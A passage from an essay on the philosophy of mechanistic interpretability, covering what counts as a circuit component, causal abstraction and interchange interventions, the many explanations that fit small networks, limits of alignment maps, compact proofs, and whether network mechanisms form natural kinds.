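Whether a backup head is a component of a mechanism depends on what we want to explain. Craver and colleagues compare redundant parts to a person's two kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own. Removing one has little effect, so the inhibition experiment fails, but both are at work in a healthy body and both lie causally between input and output. A pure backup head does not normally copy the name, so it is a component of the mechanism by which the damaged model answers "Mary",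 and of whatever makes the behaviour robust, but not of the mechanism by which the intact model answers. The 26-head circuit combines the intact and damaged models' mechanisms. Backup heads are a good reason for researchers to follow Hu and colleagues' advice and specify what they are explaining precisely enough to tell what kind of organisation the explanation has to capture.

The third kind of part passes information on unchanged, but it can still be a component. Name movers, for example, leave "Mary" unchanged, but they select the name and make it available at the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Between two layers, the residual stream only keeps the name at the same position. The stream counts as a component under ablation, patching and causal betweenness, because destroying or replacing its contents changes the answer. If components must be doing something,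 as Machamer, Darden and Craver require, moving information qualifies and merely keeping it probably doesn't. None of the experiments would reveal this distinction, which comes from the definition of a mechanism.

### Minimality and specificity to a task

Wang and colleagues require a circuit to be minimal, with no nodes irrelevant to the task. If a minimal circuit is the smallest set of nodes that can do the task, this requirement excludes too much. By the same standard, the smallest set of parts that can regulate the blood's concentration includes only one kidney, which could be either one. No De-Coupling avoids this result because a part needs to belong to at least one minimal set, not all of them, so both kidneys are components.

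Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on which components the researcher never removes. If Wang and colleagues had included the MLPs, embeddings and normalisation steps in their search, a minimal circuit would have contained at least some of them. The minimality requirement separates needed heads from unneeded ones, but it can't justify searching only among heads.

When people leave out the normalisation, they seem to have something closer to task specificity in mind. A simple score for this is (D − D′) / D, where D is the share of normal performance on the task that is lost when a part is removed, and D′ is the share lost on another task. Removing the normalisation wipes out performance on both tasks, so D and D′ are both 1 and the score is 0. For a part that only the name task needs, D′ is 0 and the score is 1.

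Specificity is weak evidence about whether a part is a component, and it can mislead in both directions. A previous token head may score low because other tasks use it too, even though it carries information about "John" in the name task. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs would score 1, even though its function has nothing to do with that game in particular. The score also depends on which tasks are compared. A head that detects repeated words may look specific to the name task when compared with subject-verb agreement, but not when compared with spotting repeated place names. Specificity is still useful for predicting the side effects of removing a part.

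A better way to exclude the normalisation is to separate what it does from what passes through it. Kästner and Crook allow any structure that serves a specific function to be a component, so researchers needn't treat the step's whole output as the unit. Apart from applying fixed learned constants, the step centres the stream and divides it by a single positive number. If a researcher replaces only that number with the one from a contrast sentence, the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" grows or shrinks, but the same name still scores higher, apart from the effect of a fixed offset. The normalisation is therefore a background condition for explaining why the model prefers "Mary" to "John".

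Wang and colleagues' measurements fit this. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output favoured that name, with a correlation above 0.81. They calculated the correlation without the final normalisation, but approximations that included it gave similar values.

For other questions, such as what causes self-repair, the same normalisation step is a component of the mechanism. It produces some of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured, so an explanation that left it out would be incomplete.

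## Several explanations that fit the same network

Even when researchers agree on which behaviour to explain and which parts of the network an explanation may mention, several incompatible explanations can pass all their tests. Philosophers call this underdetermination. How serious it is depends on whether further experiments could tell the explanations apart.

### Evidence so far and all possible evidence

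Underdetermination is temporary if the rival explanations predict different results for an observation nobody has made yet. After one generation of bacteria, for example, Meselson and Stahl's bands fitted both semi-conservative and dispersive copying of DNA, but after the second they fitted only semi-conservative copying. Underdetermination is permanent if the rivals predict the same result for every possible observation. The usual example comes from Newton, who believed in absolute space. His laws predict the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest in that space or moves through it at a constant speed.

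In 1991 the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that people are too quick to assume that a tie between theories is permanent. A theory's predictions depend on auxiliary assumptions, and what anyone can observe depends on instruments. Both change, so theories that match today may later differ in what they predict we can observe. The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks even temporary ties are worrying. He argues from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported equally well, and that they probably still fail to.

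Better instruments won't settle disputes about neural networks in the way Laudan and Leplin hoped, because researchers can already read every number in a network. New interventions may still separate two accounts, and Stanford's worry about unconceived alternatives fully applies, as the late discovery of the Pizza algorithm showed. But if two accounts agree on every input and every intervention, no future experiment on the network can separate them, as in the dispute over whether networks use one algorithm or two for modular addition.

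### Causal abstraction

To count the explanations that fit a network, we need an exact criterion for when an algorithm describes it. Many researchers use causal abstraction, a formal relation in which a simple causal model describes a detailed one and stays correct under interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version in which an algorithm is a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones, and a map translates states of the network into values of these variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if every combination of values corresponds to some state of the network and every allowed intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect.

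Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which are activation patching carried out on the network and the algorithm at once. They pick a base input and a source input. In the algorithm, they run the base input but give one variable the value it has on the source input. In the network, they do the same with the activations that supposedly hold that variable. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs then agree:

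IIA = (pairs of base and source inputs with matching outputs) / (all pairs tested)

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One algorithm computes a + b and then adds c. Another computes b + c and then adds a. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 0, 1) as the source input, and replace the intermediate sum from the base input with the one from the source input. If the network uses the first algorithm, this should give (4 + 0) + 3 = 7. If it uses the second, it should give 1 + (0 + 1) = 2. The table compares these predictions with two possible networks, both of which output the sum of their hidden units.

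| Algorithm | Prediction | Network with hidden units a + b and c | Network with hidden units a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b first | 7 | 7, if we copy the first unit | 7, if we copy the first two units |
| b + c first | 2 | 4, 5 or 7, depending on what we copy | 2, if we copy the last two units |

The two-unit network fits only the first algorithm, but the three-unit network fits both. It would also fit both for every other pair of inputs, so both algorithms have an IIA of 1 on this network. Yet it adds all three numbers in a single step, so neither algorithm describes an order in which it works.

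### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how often several explanations fit the same network when researchers can check every candidate. They trained very small multilayer perceptrons on logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Most of the networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They then used two strategies that together cover most work in the field.

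In the first, "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept the circuits that still computed XOR without error. In each of these, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate whose values matched the neuron's activations on the test data.

In the second strategy, "what-then-where", researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Fifty-six formulas of depth three or less compute XOR from AND, OR and negation. For each formula they tested, the researchers searched the network for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values with an IIA of exactly 1. They report the full counts for two networks of the same size.

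| What passed | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR without error | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms with an IIA of 1 | 2 of 2 tested | 4 of 56 tested |
| Placements of those algorithms in the network | 159 | 12 |

A set of criteria has identifiability if only one explanation can satisfy it, and neither strategy's criteria had this property here. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The first strategy's counts are, if anything, too low, because in these larger experiments the team searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

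Training conditions affected how many explanations fit a network but didn't solve the problem. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Noise in the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra neuron should be enough to rule out a quite different account.

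The totals exaggerate the disagreement, though, as the detailed lists for the second network show. Two of its four successful algorithms are

- "not both, and at least one": ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B)
- "neither both nor none": ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B))

The first two algorithms use the same neurons. A neuron interpreted as "not both" in the first is interpreted as "both" in the second, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two algorithms are related in the same way, so only two of the four are distinct if we ignore the labels.

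Other rivals differ only about states that never occur in a normal run. One circuit has 24 interpretations, and the first two on the list agree about every neuron except the output. In the first, the output is 1 whenever the neuron P before it is 0. In the second, another neuron, Q, must also be 1. P and Q are never both 0 on the four possible inputs, so the data can't separate the two interpretations, but an ordinary patch could. If we run the input (1, 1), where P is 1 and Q is 0, and copy in P from the input (0, 1), both will be 0. The output should then be 1 under the first interpretation and 0 under the second. This tie is temporary, and it arises because the where-then-what criteria use only normal runs once someone has found the circuit.

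Some of these explanations differ in more than their labels. In the second network, either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can be taken to represent A ∨ B, and the interventions already done don't decide between them.

These networks are far smaller than language models, and nobody can list every circuit in a large network. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They split it into two parts and found 3,209 error-free circuits in the small second part alone. Any working circuit in the first part can be combined with each of these, so if the whole network has one explanation, it has at least 3,209. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

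### Maps without restrictions

Méloux and colleagues assigned each variable to its own neurons, but in a language model a variable may lie along a direction spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates with an invertible function called an alignment map. They swap some of the new coordinates between runs and convert the result back into activations. In distributed alignment search, the usual method, they train the map to maximize the IIA.

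Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be simple. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a requirement, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
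3. In every layer, for each possible output, there are some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers use in practice. Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers before training, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory, because some language models may have outputs that no activation can produce.

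The proof works because the map can be arbitrarily complex. Since the activations still identify the input, the map can compute every variable of the algorithm and give each a separate coordinate. When someone swaps one of these coordinates, the translation back can use the remaining ones to compute the algorithm's new output. It then returns activations that make the network produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

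The adding network shows this on a small scale. The version with hidden units a + b and c did not fit the algorithm that computes b + c first. Suppose it also has a third hidden unit that holds a, which nothing later reads. Call the units h₁, h₂ and h₃, so the output is h₁ + h₂. We can describe the same activations with three new coordinates:

- t = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which equals b + c
- u = h₃, which equals a
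- v = h₂, which equals c

Translating back gives h₁ = t + u − v, h₂ = v and h₃ = u. If we swap t, the output is h₁ + h₂ = t + u, which is the source input's b + c plus the base input's a. The algorithm that failed before now has an IIA of 1. With the inputs used above, the output is 2, as that algorithm predicts. But the swap sets h₁ to −1, a value this unit never has when the inputs are positive, and the network still never adds b to c before adding a. The idle unit held the missing information, and the map used it to construct t, much as in Makelov and colleagues' subspace illusion.

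### Alignment with untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and measured the IIA on held-out interventions. The simplest maps left the neurons as they were, the next could only rotate or reflect the space of activations, and the most complex were small invertible neural networks.

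Their first task was to say whether two pairs of items match, meaning that both pairs contain equal items or both contain unequal items. With rotations, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the third layer. With the complex maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. So the finding that the intermediate results are in the early layers depended on the choice of map. Even in untrained networks, the complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%.

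The second task was indirect object identification in Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With complex maps, the IIA was close to 100% in untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted the algorithm to that model almost perfectly at every stage.

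An untrained model violates the fifth assumption of the theorem, so these results go beyond what Sutter and colleagues proved. However, an algorithm that stores the first item and does everything else in one step stayed at about 50% on the equality task, whichever map the team used. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the networks seem to preserve the item.

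### Putnam, Searle and Newman

Philosophers raised this problem long before transformers existed. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. A rock, for example, passes through a series of physical states, and we can pair the first with the computation's first state, the second with its second, and so on. John Searle similarly argued that, on this view, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the right structure.

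A common reply is that Putnam's pairing covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a computer running a program would also have gone into the right state if it had started from a different one. Causal abstraction incorporates this reply by requiring the match to hold under interventions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough by itself. An unrestricted map determines what counts as "the same intervention" in the network, so a researcher can choose a map that gives the desired result.

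Max Newman's 1928 objection to Bertrand Russell is an even closer parallel. Russell held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman answered that if we claim only that some relation with a certain structure holds among things, the claim is true of any collection with enough members, because we can always define such a relation by listing pairs. We therefore learn only how many things there are. Similarly, if we claim only that some map aligns an algorithm with a network, we claim little more than that the network gives the right answers and has enough distinct states. The map has the same role as the made-up auxiliary in the underdetermination theorem for hypothetico-deductive confirmation, so we similarly need independent grounds for accepting the map.

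### Restricting the maps

One way to provide such grounds is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, this restriction removed most of the spurious fits. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

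A result obtained by allowing only linear maps depends on the hypothesis about directions, so it can't be used to test that hypothesis. Some evidence contradicts the hypothesis in its simplest form, including a study cited by Sutter and colleagues in which models represented the days of the week on a circle. A researcher who allows only linear maps may therefore miss a mechanism that uses a more complicated code. The restriction also doesn't exclude every wrong algorithm, since the map that made the wrong algorithm fit the adding network was linear. Rotations and reflections, the only linear maps that Sutter and colleagues allowed, can't make it fit, because the new coordinates for b + c and for a would have to be perpendicular and they aren't.

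Researchers could instead allow any map but penalize complexity, so that an algorithm that fits with a simple map counts for more than one that needs a complicated map. Measuring map complexity is informative, since untrained Pythia models needed complex maps for a good fit, whereas simpler ones sufficed after training. But nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, where a powerful classifier may learn the task itself instead of finding what the network represents. Sutter and colleagues say their results make them inclined to believe in linear representations, but admit they can't justify this formally.

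### Requiring generalisation

A better-motivated demand is that the map should work on cases not used to train it. In the main experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When they used different names for training and testing, even the complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the complex maps still fitted perfectly and linear maps did fairly well. The earlier success with the untrained model had apparently depended on memorising names. This is the most encouraging result in the study, because a modest change to the test separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

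Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want to make this demand systematic by asking researchers to state which quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions would measure it, and which explanations the evidence can't distinguish. They call a set of such indistinguishable explanations an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable up to such a class if it is the same for every explanation in the class but differs between classes. Researchers can then use the evidence to identify the class, but not to tell which explanation in it is correct.

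Which features we can distinguish depends on how the data vary. If sentiment and topic always change together in the prompts, no analysis of those prompts can tell a sentiment feature from a topic feature. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet reveals the difference between them, although they look and weigh the same.

How well we need to separate a network's features depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier with two categories needs very little separation, because mixing the features linearly leaves the categories just as separable. For steering, it is enough to isolate the group of directions that belongs to a concept. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating each element.

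Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence, for instance when an author had patched a component and then wrote of "the circuit". They add that such wording may only be a convention of the field, so the figure is not a count of false claims.

Requiring generalisation has two limits. New inputs can't separate explanations that agree on every possible input, as the rivals in Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks do. Only new interventions can help there. Passing a test on new names also doesn't show that a map is unique, since both the complex and the linear maps did well on the trained model. Generalisation tests are better at exposing maps that have memorised their training data than at choosing between maps that haven't.

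### Replacing tests with proofs

The third reply is to replace testing on samples with proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations of a network to prove that the network is accurate. The networks studied are one-layer, attention-only transformers that find the largest number in a short list.

We can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on every list, but the number of lists grows quickly. With 64 possible numbers and four places, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million. An explanation can shorten the proof. For example, if a head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, we can calculate from the weights how wrong the attention and copying could be at worst, without running every list. This gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

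*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a bound close to the true accuracy with little computation. If the explanation is bad, the bound is loose or the computation isn't reduced, but the bound is still valid. This is an advantage over faithfulness scores and IIA, on which a bad explanation can do well. Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of the bound could be used to grade how faithful the explanation was.

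So far such proofs have been very difficult. Even in tiny networks, Gross and colleagues could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies. The main obstacle was unstructured error. An explanation leaves out many small effects, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same wrong direction, although in practice they may mostly cancel. These allowances add up and loosen the bound. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases, which would give up some of the certainty that made proofs attractive.

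A compact proof establishes that an explanation contains enough true information about the weights to guarantee the behaviour. This is a strong result, but it doesn't make the explanation unique, since two different explanations could each lead to a short proof of the same bound.

### Whether it matters

A realist about circuits holds that a circuit claim is true or false of the network, regardless of how anyone wants to use it. Much of the field writes as if this were true. Méloux and colleagues cite researchers, including Wang and colleagues, who speak of discovering "the circuit" for a behaviour. They treat two explanations of a behaviour as incompatible if the explanations give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A realist who accepts that standard has to say that nearly all of the 45,543 interpretations are false and that researchers can't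 identify the true one using the field's criteria.

Others regard such rival explanations as equivalent descriptions. Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's version of mechanics. The two start from different quantities but always make the same predictions, and few physicists worry about which is true. The XOR formulas with exchanged labels are surely a case of this kind. The two locations for A ∨ B can also be reconciled, since it can be true of both neurons that swapping them transfers the value. The two claims conflict only if each includes the further claim that the value is nowhere else. Realists can accept this and remain realists if they claim less about any one circuit.

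Pragmatists would judge explanations by their usefulness. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda (who led the work on the Clock) and others proposed in 2025 that researchers should pick measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to some ultimate goal, and judge their methods by results on those tasks. By this standard, if two circuits are equally useful, it doesn't matter which is "the" circuit. One advantage of this approach is that researchers would disregard scores that even random networks can achieve.

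Joshi and colleagues object that success on a chosen task matters only if it carries over to the goal, and that whether it carries over depends on whether the method found the right structure. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. This is a good objection to judging by a single task, but a pragmatist can answer it by testing on more varied tasks. The two sides would still disagree about whether a theory of identifiability would predict the failures better than trial and error does. Joshi and colleagues offer more argument than evidence that it would.

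Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, has defended the older goal of completely reverse engineering networks. Non-uniqueness is less of a threat to this goal than it first seems, because a complete account of the second XOR network would include both neurons for A ∨ B and describe what each contributes. Many rival circuits would become parts of one description. But a description that includes every redundant part of a large model may be hardly shorter than the model's weights.

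This dispute is much less serious once we distinguish temporary ties from permanent ones. If no input or intervention could ever separate two accounts, no practical decision can depend on which is true, and even a realist loses little by calling them equivalent. But pragmatists have as much reason as realists to worry about temporary ties. Suppose two circuits can each produce a dangerous behaviour, and a developer finds and removes only one. The model can still produce the behaviour, even though her explanation passed every test she ran.

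## Natural kinds

Researchers who find a mechanism in one network usually hope to learn something about others. If every prefix-matching head they have examined also copies, they expect the next one to copy too. Whether this is reasonable depends on how they have grouped the cases. Finding that three samples of silver melt at 962 °C is excellent evidence that a fourth will too, but finding that three coins from someone's pocket are silver is poor evidence that the fourth coin is silver.

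Philosophers call a class projectible if observing some of its members justifies inferences about the others. On one old view, projectible classes are natural kinds, which support induction and explanation because they reflect real structure in the world.

### Goodman's riddle

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much depends on the choice of class. In a version of his example, an object is "grue" if

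- someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue.

An object is grue if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, and it is also grue because it was examined before 2030. The same observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second hypothesis implies that emeralds not examined before 2030 are blue. If we replace "blue" with "purple" in the definition, the same observations fit the prediction that those emeralds are purple.

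Hempel's account of confirmation can't separate the two hypotheses, because each emerald is an instance of both. The hypothetico-deductive account does no better. Let k state that someone examined a certain emerald before 2030. Each hypothesis, together with k, entails that this emerald is green, and k alone does not, so a green emerald confirms both. In Bayes' theorem, both hypotheses give the evidence e a probability of 1, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes:

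P(all green | e) / P(all grue | e) = P(all green) / P(all grue)

Anyone who finds "all green" more credible must therefore have found it more credible before looking at any emeralds.

We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Suppose "bleen" means the reverse, blue if someone examines the object before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Legitimate properties can also involve thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on confirmation cites Howson's example of water, which is in one state below 0 °C and another above it. Similarly, prefix-matching heads might copy in small models and do something else in large ones. A researcher who has examined only small models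 can't dismiss this possibility just because it involves a threshold.

Goodman's answer was that people have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none. This describes our habits but doesn't explain why emeralds should conform to them. It also helps little in a young field, where few terms have a long record.

### Quine's answer

Quine proposed in 1969 that induction works when the cases are of the same kind. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds when one is green and the other is blue. He thought evolution had given people an innate sense of similarity good enough for everyday induction, and that science corrects it. For example, things of the same colour strike us as alike, but science finds no deep similarity between them.

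Similarity is hard to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), Quine considered counting the properties that two things share. But if every set of objects counts as a property, all pairs are equally similar. For example, five objects form 32 sets, and any two of the five belong together to exactly eight of them. Counting only natural properties would require knowing which properties are natural. So "natural" is as hard to define as "confirms", the term it was supposed to explain.

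Quine expected mature sciences to replace the general notion of similarity with more specific ones. Zoologists, for instance, can judge how similar two animals are by how recently they had a common ancestor. They can apply this standard even though Goodman's riddle remains unsolved.

Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, also sets the riddle aside. He calls a predicate P projectible relative to Q if we can legitimately infer from "x is P" that x is Q. "Emerald" is projectible relative to "green" but not to "oval". He admits that this takes legitimate inference for granted, but it is enough for comparing classes. If a sample is gold, we can infer that it melts at 1337 K, that its density is 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre, and much else. Dirt may be sand, oil or soot, so we can infer little about a sample of it except that it is unwanted, which is arguably part of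 what "dirt" means.

Projectibility therefore comes in degrees, depending on how reliable the inferences are and how many different properties they cover. John Stuart Mill thought a real kind must have an inexhaustible number of properties. Charles Sanders Peirce objected that one important property beyond those in the definition was enough. Most examples fall between these two extremes.

### Four accounts of kinds

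Essentialists hold that each kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all its members must have and nothing else can have. Saul Kripke argued that a metal that looked just like gold but didn't have atomic number 79 would not be gold. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that seems exactly like water but has a different chemical composition, and concluded that it would not be water. Chemical elements suit this account because they have sharp boundaries. No element lies between chlorine, which has 17 protons in its nucleus, and argon, which has 18.

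The philosopher Nathan Salmon objected that such arguments already assume, without stating it, the essentialist claim that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. Even for gold, many properties depend on its mass number (the total number of protons and neutrons) as well as its atomic number, and Khalidi points out that only a few isotopes last long enough to show them.

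Biological species fit essentialism badly, since a mutation can remove almost any trait from an animal without changing its species. Richard Boyd therefore proposed that kinds are homeostatic property clusters. The members of a kind share most of a group of properties, and a causal mechanism keeps those properties together. No single property is essential, and the boundaries can be vague. In a species, the causes include interbreeding and a shared environment. For example, people taller than 2.5 metres tend to have serious illnesses and fewer children, so they remain rare in the next generation. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, applies the account to diseases, where the disease process explains why certain symptoms, responses to treatment and outcomes tend to occur together.

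Khalidi thinks Boyd's account is too narrow, because nothing regulates the properties of gold in the way that selection regulates height. He keeps the emphasis on causes but drops the regulating mechanism. On his account, a kind has core properties that cause many others, given suitable background conditions. Gold's atomic number and mass number cause its atomic radius, among other properties, and, when many gold atoms come together, the density and melting point of the metal. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a natural kind is a node from which many arrows lead, directly or indirectly, to other properties.

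According to John Dupré's promiscuous realism, many classifications can be equally real even when they cut across one another. Gardeners call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", but botanists put neither in the genus *Lilium*. Dupré regards both classifications as legitimate, because each follows real similarities that matter for some purpose. He says the same of biologists' rival definitions of species.

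The name "jade" covers two different minerals, so an essentialist would say there are two kinds. Boyd and Khalidi would probably agree, because the properties of the two minerals have different causes. Dupré could accept both the mineralogist's two kinds and the carver's single kind, provided the carver's class supports reliable predictions about carving.

### Craver's argument

Boyd wanted causal mechanisms to determine the boundaries between kinds, so that people would not have to draw them by convention. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), argues that mechanisms can't do this without our help. He takes "mechanism" in the sense he had developed with Machamer and Darden. The argument runs:

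1. A natural kind is a cluster of properties that a mechanism keeps together.
2. So we should split a supposed kind if two kinds of mechanism lie behind it, and merge two supposed kinds if the same kind of mechanism lies behind both.
3. To do this, we must decide which mechanisms matter, which of them count as the same, and where each begins and ends.
4. The causal structure of the world doesn't fully settle these questions, and our answers depend partly on what we want to explain.
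5. So the resulting kinds also depend partly on what we want to explain.

*Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* gives a famous example of the second step. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H. M. He could still learn new skills but could no longer form memories of facts and events. Researchers concluded from this case and animal studies that different mechanisms underlie the two abilities, so "memory" lumps together two kinds.

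The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, divide Craver's case for that step into three problems.

The first problem is how much detail two mechanisms must share to belong to the same kind. No two hippocampi are exactly alike, and neither are two attention heads from separately trained networks, so if we insisted on a match in every detail, hardly any kind would have a second member. Craver argues that any detectable difference has some effect on what the mechanism does, so we can't solve this by counting only the differences that have an effect. We can call an effect too small to matter, but that judgement depends on our purpose.

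Deciding which parts belong to a mechanism raises a similar problem, because the answer depends on what we want to explain. GPT-2 small's final normalisation, for example, may count as a component in one explanation but not in another. If the mechanism defines the kind, we may get a different kind when we try to explain something else.

The third problem is that mechanisms and clusters don't always match one to one. People can contract HIV through sex or through shared syringes, and the same disease follows. Someone preventing infections has reason to distinguish the two routes, but someone treating patients has reason to group the cases together. Conversely, in syphilis the same original cause can lead to different conditions in different patients.

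### Replies to Craver

Craver concludes that convention plays a partial but unavoidable role, which is compatible with a good deal of realism. Our interests determine which question we ask without determining the answer. Researchers chose to ask which abilities depend on the hippocampus, but that choice did not affect what H. M. could still learn. Hacking remarks in *Natural Kinds* (2007) that a class may be relevant to us because of facts about the stars or the nucleus of an atom. Boyd himself accepted some dependence on interests.

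Boyd's defenders also point out that he never required one mechanism for each kind. Several causes together may keep the members of a species similar, so finding a second mechanism doesn't force us to split the kind. This weakens Craver's second step, but we still have to decide which mechanisms to include and how to tell them apart.

Onishi and Serpico argue that replacing mechanisms with Khalidi's causal networks doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose property Q₁ produces P when it occurs with either Q₂ or Q₃. We can draw this as one node, "Q₁ and either Q₂ or Q₃", or as two, "Q₁ and Q₂" and "Q₁ and Q₃". Both drawings describe the same causes, but kinds are nodes, so whether there is one kind or two depends on which drawing we choose. If we included temperature in the nodes, gold at two slightly different temperatures could even count as two kinds.

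Matthew Slater drops causes from the definition and requires only that the cluster of properties be stable enough for induction and explanation. This allows elementary particles to count as natural kinds, since no known mechanism keeps an electron's mass, charge and spin together. Onishi and Serpico reply that some inductions make sense only if we consider the process behind the cluster. They seem to be right, because we can often predict where a correlation will break down if we know its cause, but seldom if we know only that it has held so far.

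Finding classes with an algorithm still involves human choices. Onishi and Serpico note that people have to choose the algorithm and its settings when they use one to extract broad causal variables from detailed data. Similarly, a researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder chooses the size of its dictionary.

Some classifications are still better than others. Onishi and Serpico object to treating every interest-relative class that follows some causal feature as equally natural, because that ignores the practical side of calling a kind natural. This is a fair challenge to Dupré, who needs to explain why some of his many real classifications are so much more useful than others.

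### Whether made things can form kinds

A natural kind is supposed to reflect the structure of the world and not human interests and actions. In chemistry, man-made things can still belong to natural kinds, so the fact that neural networks exist only because people built them may not rule out natural kinds among their parts. Vitamin C from a factory is the same kind of substance as vitamin C from an orange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rutherfordium, a synthetic element, as a good candidate for a natural kind. It expresses more doubt about bismuth germanate, an entirely synthetic compound used in particle detectors.

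The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways, distinguished by André Kukla, that facts can depend on people. People may physically bring something about, as when they make rutherfordium. Their belief in something may make it true, as when fear of a bank run starts one. Or a fact may consist in people's accepting a convention. Rutherfordium depends on people only in the first way, because physicists make it but don't decide how quickly the atoms decay. The same is true of what a network learns. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but not the individual weights or what a given head will do.

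Khalidi gives an example of manufactured objects that do not form a natural kind. A billionaire has a factory produce identical widgets that serve no purpose. The widgets share many properties, such as length and mass, but only because the blueprint specifies them. These properties don't cause one another or reliably lead to others, so from knowing that something is a widget, we can infer only what is in the blueprint.

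Some facts about networks resemble facts about the widgets. All the attention heads in GPT-2 small have the same dimensions because its developers specified them. But nobody specified that prefix-matching heads should also copy, so a researcher who defines induction heads by prefix matching alone makes a discovery when they find that these heads also copy. In a network compiled with Tracr, by contrast, someone wrote the mechanism into the program, so finding it there is more like measuring a widget.

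Networks also raise a problem about copying. Ruth Millikan calls classes such as dogs and 1969 Plymouth Valiants "copied kinds", because their members are alike as a result of reproduction or manufacture from the same design. Copying is a causal process, as Khalidi points out, so a fault in one Valiant can be good evidence about the others, though it tells us less about cars in general. Likewise, a million downloads of GPT-2 small have the same weights, so finding an attention head in all of them is no better evidence about other models than finding it in one. Networks trained separately, from different random starting points, provide much better evidence.

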